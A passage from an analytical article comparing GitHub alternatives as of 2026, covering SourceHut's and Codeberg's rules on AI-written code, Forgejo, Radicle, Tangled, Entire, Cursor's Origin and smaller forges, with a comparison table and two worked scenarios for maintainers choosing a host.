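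The word "original" creates an exception for mirrors. The Linux kernel accepts some AI-assisted code, so SourceHut would not suit it as a main host. But a kernel developer can keep a personal copy of Linux on SourceHut and prepare patches there. A group that maintains one part of the kernel and bans LLMs in its own work can also host that part there, whatever the rest of the kernel allows. SourceHut discourages developers from asking an LLM to review their code or look for security holes, but allows it if they write the code themselves.

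SourceHut trusts users to be honest about AI use, as it already does when it gives people free or cheaper service without asking for proof that they need it. It won't use software to detect AI-written code or go looking for hidden use, but users who lie about using AI can lose their accounts. Existing projects may keep their AI-written code if they adopt a policy against adding more, and SourceHut says it will act against anyone who harasses them over it. Projects that want to keep using AI have to leave, but there is no fixed deadline. SourceHut suggests that they run their own forge, join a public Forgejo server or go back to GitHub.

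At least one user, Hårek, has decided to leave SourceHut. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes using LLMs for grunt work, proofreading and planning migrations, with no intention of stopping. That sounds like limited use that Codeberg still permits, so some people who leave SourceHut over AI could move there.

### Why SourceHut went further than Codeberg

SourceHut's staff made the decision after a discussion with users, who broadly supported restrictions. SourceHut's case for the new rule is mainly ethical, but the staff also had practical reasons. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025), SourceHut's founder Drew DeVault reported spending between 20% and 100% of each week fending off AI companies' crawlers.

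SourceHut describes its mission as making free software better, and argues that AI companies do the opposite by taking free software without regard for its licences and charging people to use closed models trained on it. It also objects to people using LLMs to rewrite programs and escape their copyleft terms, and gives the library chardet as an example. SourceHut admits that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them, but thinks the harms, above all to the climate, outweigh these benefits. Planned AI infrastructure is expected to use about as much electricity as India. SourceHut also blames AI for low-paid labour, surveillance and the loss of programmers' skills.

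The climate argument fits SourceHut's rule better than Codeberg's. SourceHut lets projects keep their old AI-written code if they stop generating more, which makes sense if the aim is to reduce future use of LLMs. SourceHut also lets people have an LLM review their code, which makes less sense because that uses electricity too.

SourceHut also tries to explain why it has a policy on AI but not on every other political question. Its staff have views on Palestine, for example, but think a policy on it would cause controversy without helping anyone. They also think they lack the knowledge to write a good one, whereas they do know about software. This reasoning should reassure users who fear a rule about foreign policy, but almost any future rule about how people write code would fall within the staff's expertise.

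SourceHut says many of its features work without an account, so people can often take part with just an email address. Maganti praises it as focused and transparent, but notes in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* that most GitHub users don't know its email-based workflow. SourceHut still called itself a public alpha in 2025. Its users choose a price they can afford, and it has charged for CI since about 2021, when people were abusing the free service to mine cryptocurrency.

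The two best-known mission-driven hosts both restrict AI-written code. Maintainers of a project that relies heavily on AI have to choose between commercial hosts, a server run by themselves or someone else, and newer, still experimental networks.

### GitLab and Bitbucket

Maganti calls GitLab capable but "incredibly corporate", even more so than GitHub, and finds it worse for stumbling across projects and developers. GitLab has no known ban on AI-written code and little reason to adopt one, since it sells itself to companies as an "intelligent orchestration platform". It is also preparing for more AI-written code with Project Switch, which 21CTO's *Is GitHub Crumbling?* lists among several attempts to rebuild code hosting for the traffic that agents create.

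Maganti's verdict on GitLab still seems fair in late 2026, but it matters less to some projects than to others. Maintainers who mainly want to merge pull requests will hardly mind that GitLab is corporate. GitLab calls pull requests "merge requests", but a GitHub user would soon get used to that. Some contributors will already have a GitLab account, perhaps from work, though far fewer than have one on GitHub.

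Maganti found that Bitbucket lacked an open-source community, and it still seems to. In *Before GitHub*, Ronacher recalls moving projects to Bitbucket when it "still felt like a serious alternative place for Open Source projects", which implies that it no longer does. Bitbucket may suit a company that already uses it and wants to publish some code, but a project that needs outside contributors has little reason to prefer it to GitLab.

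### Running Forgejo or joining someone else's server

Maintainers who install Forgejo on their own server can set their own AI rule and storage limits and decide when to do maintenance. Maganti objects that strangers won't sign up for a forge that hosts one project, and newer versions of Forgejo don't change that.

It has become easier to run Forgejo for a long time without a major upgrade. Version 15, released on 16 April 2026, will receive fixes until 15 July 2027, according to Forgejo (2026). But someone has to install those fixes. Forgejo's developers had issued two security releases for version 15 by late May and planned a third for 10 June, or about one every two and a half weeks. A maintainer who goes on holiday for a month could leave a known security hole unpatched. Maintainers would also have to make backups, remove spam and deal with the crawlers that troubled DeVault.

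A project that joins a public Forgejo server doesn't have to run its own. Codeberg's ban doesn't apply there, but the operator may have a similar rule or adopt one later. These servers also vary in size and in how long they are likely to last. A project should find out who runs the server, who pays for it and how much notice users would get before it closed.

Hosterra, a small European forge, gives an idea of what such hosts can offer, although it doesn't say whether it runs Forgejo. It accepts public and private projects, limits packages to 1 GB per user, and warns that it may not suit people with many projects. It planned to add CI in the second quarter of 2026 and links to other forges in the fourth. Without those links, moving there means asking everyone to open another account, as a private server would.

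### Connecting separate forges

*GitHub Was Never About the Source Code*, a developer's essay written during a GitHub outage, calls GitHub the only "Facebook" its author still visits. The author would be happy for code to be hosted anywhere if developers could share stars, comments and project updates through a common network. Such a network closely resembles Maganti's social layer, and at least three projects are trying to build parts of it.

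*2026-18* (2026), notes by one of Tangled's founders, gives a way to compare the options by how people communicate about code. All of them use Git to move the code itself. To discuss it, Linux developers use email, and most others use GitHub's website. Forgejo's developers want separate servers to exchange messages. Radicle stores the discussions in the repository with the code, and Tangled uses a protocol from the social network Bluesky.

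#### Forgejo federation

Suppose a student with an account on a university's Forgejo server finds a bug in a project on another server. The student now has to create an account on that server to report it. With federation, the student could write the report on the university's server, which would send it to the project's server along with the student's address. A maintainer's reply would come back the same way. People could then use one account on many forges, which would deal with the largest obstacle to self-hosting.

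Maganti doesn't consider federation practical yet, because its developers expect breaking changes and have not built moderation or access control for it. The missing controls matter because a server that accepts reports from any other server needs a way to refuse floods of abuse or junk. Forgejo (2026) reported progress on federation early in the year, but the work remains unfinished.

Federation alone wouldn't help people find projects either. The student can report the bug only after finding the project, and a small server has no feed or search page that covers all the other servers.

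#### Radicle

Radicle copies repositories directly between users' computers, without a central host, and stores issues and proposed patches with the code. If Codeberg's projects had been on Radicle in November, losing one domain name would not have cut people off from their code and issues, as long as other computers held copies.

A host's opinion of AI also matters much less on Radicle, because no single association or company can remove a project from every computer. People who keep copies can still choose what to store, and a project can set its own rules about contributions.

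Maganti finds Radicle interesting but too immature for a public project. Visitors can read a repository on its website, but to report a bug they have to install its command-line program or desktop app. Installing an unfamiliar program could easily take as long as the sign-up that reduced the calendar app's bug reports by two thirds, so although Radicle protects a project's discussions well, it makes them hard for newcomers to join. Maganti also points out that Radicle lacks releases and package hosting, and that only loosely connected community projects provide CI for it.

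#### Tangled

Maganti is more interested in Tangled than in the others, though this is "based mostly on gut feel". Its home page immediately shows visitors interesting projects, as GitHub's used to. It is also the only one of the three that tries to provide accounts, conventions and discovery together.

Tangled uses the AT Protocol, which Bluesky developed so that people could use one identity across different apps. Anyone with a Bluesky account can use it on Tangled. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, they can send a bug report or pull request to a project on any server in the network, follow friends, star repositories and browse trending projects. A project can therefore run on its own server without requiring each contributor to create a new account. Tangled also supports stacked pull requests.

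Tangled welcomes AI-written projects. Agents can create repositories, submit pull requests and review code there, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). To help maintainers decide whom to trust, Tangled has added vouching, which lets contributors build a reputation. Vouching can help maintainers sort contributions, but they still need to read them, because a newcomer with no reputation could make a useful change.

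Tangled is still tiny. It reported more than 7,000 users and 5,000 repositories when it announced its funding in March 2026. Codeberg had nearly 30 times as many accounts in late 2025, and GitHub about 26,000 times as many. Many more people have Bluesky accounts, which makes it easier for them to sign up for Tangled, but most of them aren't looking for code to fix.

It was also still in alpha when Maganti wrote. One of its founders spent most of a week fending off bots after a post about federation became popular on Hacker News. It is also weak for private work, because the AT Protocol originally handled only public data, and its extension for non-public data reached alpha on 20 August 2026, according to Atproto (2026). Maintainers who need to discuss an unfixed security hole should probably do it somewhere else for now.

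Tangled's network isn't fully independent either. In *Protocol checkin fall 2025* (2025), Bluesky acknowledged that it owned and operated the directory that tracks people's identities, and said it planned to transfer the directory to a Swiss association. Until that happens, an outage or policy change at one company could affect people on many servers.

### New forges from AI companies

Several companies see GitHub's trouble with agents as a business opportunity. Projects on their forges don't face Codeberg's objection to AI, but the forges are mostly designed to help people manage agents rather than to help strangers improve a project together.

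#### Entire

Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's former chief executive, now runs a competitor called Entire. In July 2026, Entire offered only mirrors of GitHub repositories and had a waiting list. On 26 October it became a full host open to anyone, though it is still a preview (Cornelißen, *Entire öffnet Forge*, 2026).

Entire replaces pull requests with "Trails". Dohmke argues that when coding agents and review agents reply to one another, a pull request becomes a long record that only agents read. On a Trail, several review agents separately check each new version and score it, giving reasons. Entire's own repositories often include scores for security, "slop" and whether a person needs to review the change. Bishop (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO launches rival platform built for AI coding agents*, reports that the aim is to let developers merge code without reading every line.

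That might work well for a team with too much generated code to read. But several favourable scores wouldn't prove that the code is safe, since review agents may all miss the same mistake. Agent review also wouldn't satisfy Codeberg's wish for projects that people understand.

Kelly (2026), in *Former GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke's startup just unveiled a GitHub alternative*, reports Entire's claim that developers can push code up to 89 times faster than on GitHub. Speed matters when hundreds of agents are pushing at once, but it doesn't indicate how often the site will be down, which is what Ghostty's maintainers would want to know.

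Investors including Microsoft's venture fund M12 have put $60 million into Entire at a valuation of $300 million, according to Axios' *Former GitHub CEO launches AI coding startup* (2026). People who leave GitHub because they dislike Microsoft may be disappointed by Entire's backers. Dohmke also invested in Tangled's €3.8 million funding round. Both companies will eventually have to earn enough to satisfy their investors, so their present terms are not a reliable guide to what they will charge in five years.

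#### Origin and OpenAI's unreleased forge

The maker of the AI code editor Cursor began rolling out its own forge on 17 August, the day of one of GitHub's worst outages of the year. SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company three days earlier, according to eWeek's *Cursor Expands Beyond Its AI Editor With Origin Code Hosting* (2026).

Cursor's *Origin* describes the forge as an early beta for people on paid plans. It supports pull requests, and outside CI services can run a project's existing GitHub Actions workflows, which could save maintainers a lot of rewriting. But the documentation describes sharing code with a Cursor team and doesn't mention public repositories. Origin may suit a small company whose developers all use Cursor, but an open-source project that wants bug reports from strangers would need another site for them.

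People can also keep a project on GitHub and view a synchronised copy in Origin. Cursor's *Origin Code Hosting* explains that pushes still go to GitHub with this setup. Developers might get a nicer place to read and comment, but they couldn't push during a GitHub outage unless they had moved the project's main repository to Origin.

OpenAI may become another competitor to GitHub. *OpenAI Is Developing an Internal Alternative to Microsoft's GitHub* (Palazzolo and Holmes, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI was building a forge after GitHub outages interrupted its engineers' work. Techzine's *OpenAI builds development platform as an alternative to GitHub* reported that employees were considering offering it to customers. OpenAI does not seem to have released it, so maintainers can't plan on using it.

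#### Two smaller companies

Pushin.eu may be the closest thing to Maganti's "deliberately boring company". Peter Ullrich, a developer in the Netherlands, began building it in April 2026 and intends to open it to everyone in early 2027. For now, joining requires an invitation, but anyone can read the public code. Pushin.eu's *Git hosting that never leaves Europe* promises a focus on availability, no AI buttons all over the site and no training on users' code. Pushin.eu plans to charge individuals and teams about as much as GitHub and GitLab do.

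The site's rule on AI is "Bots are welcome. Slop gets blocked", which is less strict than the phrase "built for humans" might suggest. Ullrich plans to use contributors' reputations and other signals to flag contributions that look poor, and maintainers would make the final decision. New contributors would be able to open only a limited number of issues and pull requests in other people's projects. These rules would address low-quality contributions without requiring anyone to prove who wrote the code.

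A project moving to Pushin.eu can keep its old issue numbers, dates and authors' names, and many scripts written for GitHub should need only a new address. The servers are in Paris. But one person runs the forge, which makes it a risky place to host an important project, however sensible its plans. Needing an invitation also makes signing up even harder than on Codeberg. Pushin.eu could become a good answer to Maganti in a few years, but for now it is mostly just promising.

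Gitdot takes a firmer line against AI features. Public projects are free, private ones cost money, and there is no AI copilot, according to Huge Magazine (2026). The lack of a copilot doesn't mean that Gitdot bans users from uploading AI-written code. When its developers presented it in June, people could create and import repositories, but it lacked issues, pull requests and CI, according to HN Showcase. Until it adds those, it is closer to a Git server than a replacement for GitHub.

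### The options compared

The table uses the six tests from the start of the section. Codeberg is included for comparison.

| Host | AI-written code | Existing accounts | Familiar workflow | Discovery | Reliability | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, with a mirror elsewhere | Allowed | Most developers | Yes | Best of these | Frequent incidents; mirror protects the code | Microsoft, for most public projects |
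| Codeberg | Banned if it makes up most of a project | About 200,000 in late 2025 | Yes | Fair | Small team; lost its domain for a morning | Members and donors |
| SourceHut | Banned in new work | Email is often enough | Only to people used to email | Project index | Public alpha in 2025 | Users, according to their means |
| GitLab | No known ban | Some developers | Mostly | Weaker than GitHub | Check its recent record | Mainly companies |
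| Bitbucket | No known ban | Some, often through work | Mostly | Weak | Check its recent record | Mainly companies |
| Own Forgejo server | Project decides | None | Yes | None | Depends on the maintainers | The project |
| Another public Forgejo server | Operator decides | Few | Yes | Weak | Depends on the operator | Operator, donors or users |
| Radicle | Project decides | Few | No | Weak | Many copies, immature software | People who run the computers |
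| Tangled | Allowed | Anyone on Bluesky | Yes | Good design, few people | Alpha | Investors, for now |
| Entire | Allowed | Few | Partly; Trails are new | Unproven | Preview | Investors, for now |
| Origin | Allowed | Paying Cursor users | Yes | None for strangers | Early beta | Subscribers |
| Pushin.eu | Allowed, but junk is marked | Invited users only | Yes | List of public projects | Beta, one developer | Subscribers from 2027 |

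No host does well on every test. GitHub is strong on all of them except the one that made many projects want to leave. GitLab has the fewest serious weaknesses among the hosts that accept AI-written projects. Tangled has the best plan for Maganti's social layer, but the plan doesn't yet give projects people to review their pull requests. Different projects should also weight the six tests very differently.

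### An AI-heavy tool that is tired of outages

Suppose three people maintain a program that searches the records of past sessions with coding agents. Agents write about 80% of its code, and one of the maintainers reviews all of it. The program has a few thousand users, and several dozen strangers report bugs each month. The maintainers like GitHub's AI features but are tired of waiting for its CI to recover.

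SourceHut would exclude the tool both because AI writes its code and because it helps people use AI. Codeberg's clause would ban it too, although the guidelines might protect it if its community impressed the moderators. The maintainers would be unwise to move to Codeberg and rely on that.

Maintainers should first work out who is losing time to the outages. GitHub had an open incident for about one hour in twelve between April and October. Even if nobody could file a bug report during an incident, and nobody came back later to file it, the incidents would have prevented about 6 of the 75 reports in the calendar example. Moving alone to a new forge would prevent 50. So maintainers who mainly worry about losing bug reports should stay on GitHub.

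The time maintainers lose to outages is a better reason to leave. If three maintainers each lose four hours a month, they lose 12 hours between them. A move that takes 60 hours would save as much time as it took after five months if the new host had no outages, or after ten months if it had half as many. These numbers are invented, but maintainers could keep a journal like Hashimoto's for a month and replace them with their own.

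A sensible first step for these projects would be to stay on GitHub and mirror their code to GitLab. They would keep their issues, stars and contributors, and the free CI that GitHub provides for public repositories. GitHub also now offers pull request limits to help maintainers control how much people send them. To test an urgent fix on the mirror during a GitHub outage, projects would need to have written and tried a second set of CI instructions for GitLab beforehand. Their pull requests would still be stuck on GitHub.

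If the projects still lost too much time, GitLab would be the safest place to move completely today, because its product is finished rather than in preview and it has no known objection to their code. But they would lose some casual contributors and most of the visibility they get on GitHub.

Entire is a risky but interesting option. It has far fewer users than GitHub, but its users work with agents, and this tool is made for them. The calendar example suggested that a new forge needs only a few related projects to make signing up worthwhile. A tool for agents might therefore find enough contributors on Entire long before a photo program would. The maintainers could first try it with a small side project to see how often the site fails, whether the review scores are useful and what happens to prices after the preview.

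### A library that wants no AI-written code

Suppose five volunteers maintain a library for drawing maps. They write it by hand, refuse AI-written patches and object to Copilot on principle. The library has nothing to do with AI, and most of its contributors use pull requests.

SourceHut seems the natural choice for the volunteers because it has the same rule as their project. Anyone who sent them a generated patch, or even a generated email, would break the host's terms as well as the project's. Contributors who know how to send patches by email might not need an account. DeVault also announced in April 2025 that SourceHut would forbid people to collect its data for training AI models. A company could ignore the ban, but it fits what the volunteers want.

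They would give up pull requests, though, and would have to pay for CI. The library might also no longer be welcome if they later added a feature that let people describe a map to an LLM, even if they wrote the feature themselves. These five seem unlikely to do that, but the restriction could affect users who write add-ons.

Codeberg would probably suit the volunteers better. Its clause allows far more AI-written code than they do, but they can ban it in their own project, as Gentoo and Zig have. Contributors would already be familiar with pull requests, and the volunteers would be among other projects with similar views. Neither host scans for generated code, so the volunteers would have to catch most unwanted patches themselves. SourceHut's stricter rule would make their position clearer to newcomers but save them little reviewing.

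The weak point is Codeberg's capacity to keep the site running. The volunteers could reduce that risk by keeping their own Forgejo server ready for emergencies. According to Forgejo, one CI machine has been able to take jobs from both Codeberg and a private Forgejo server since February, so the volunteers wouldn't need to buy or maintain a second machine for tests. But five volunteers may not want to install security updates every few weeks on a backup server, and an ordinary mirror would protect the code with less work.

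They could put that mirror on GitHub, which would help people find the library. Some supporters might see this as a betrayal. It would also expose the code to the site they objected to, but the library's free licence already lets anyone upload a copy there. A notice on the mirror directing people to Codeberg would give them most of the benefit without having to work on GitHub every day.

Staying on GitHub would keep more contributors and cost the volunteers nothing. They could still reject AI-written patches and use GitHub's pull request limits. But they would have to work every day on a site whose owner wants them to use Copilot, and a mirror elsewhere wouldn't change that. Even if GitHub became more reliable, it would still be the wrong host for these volunteers, though not for the people who make the agent tool.
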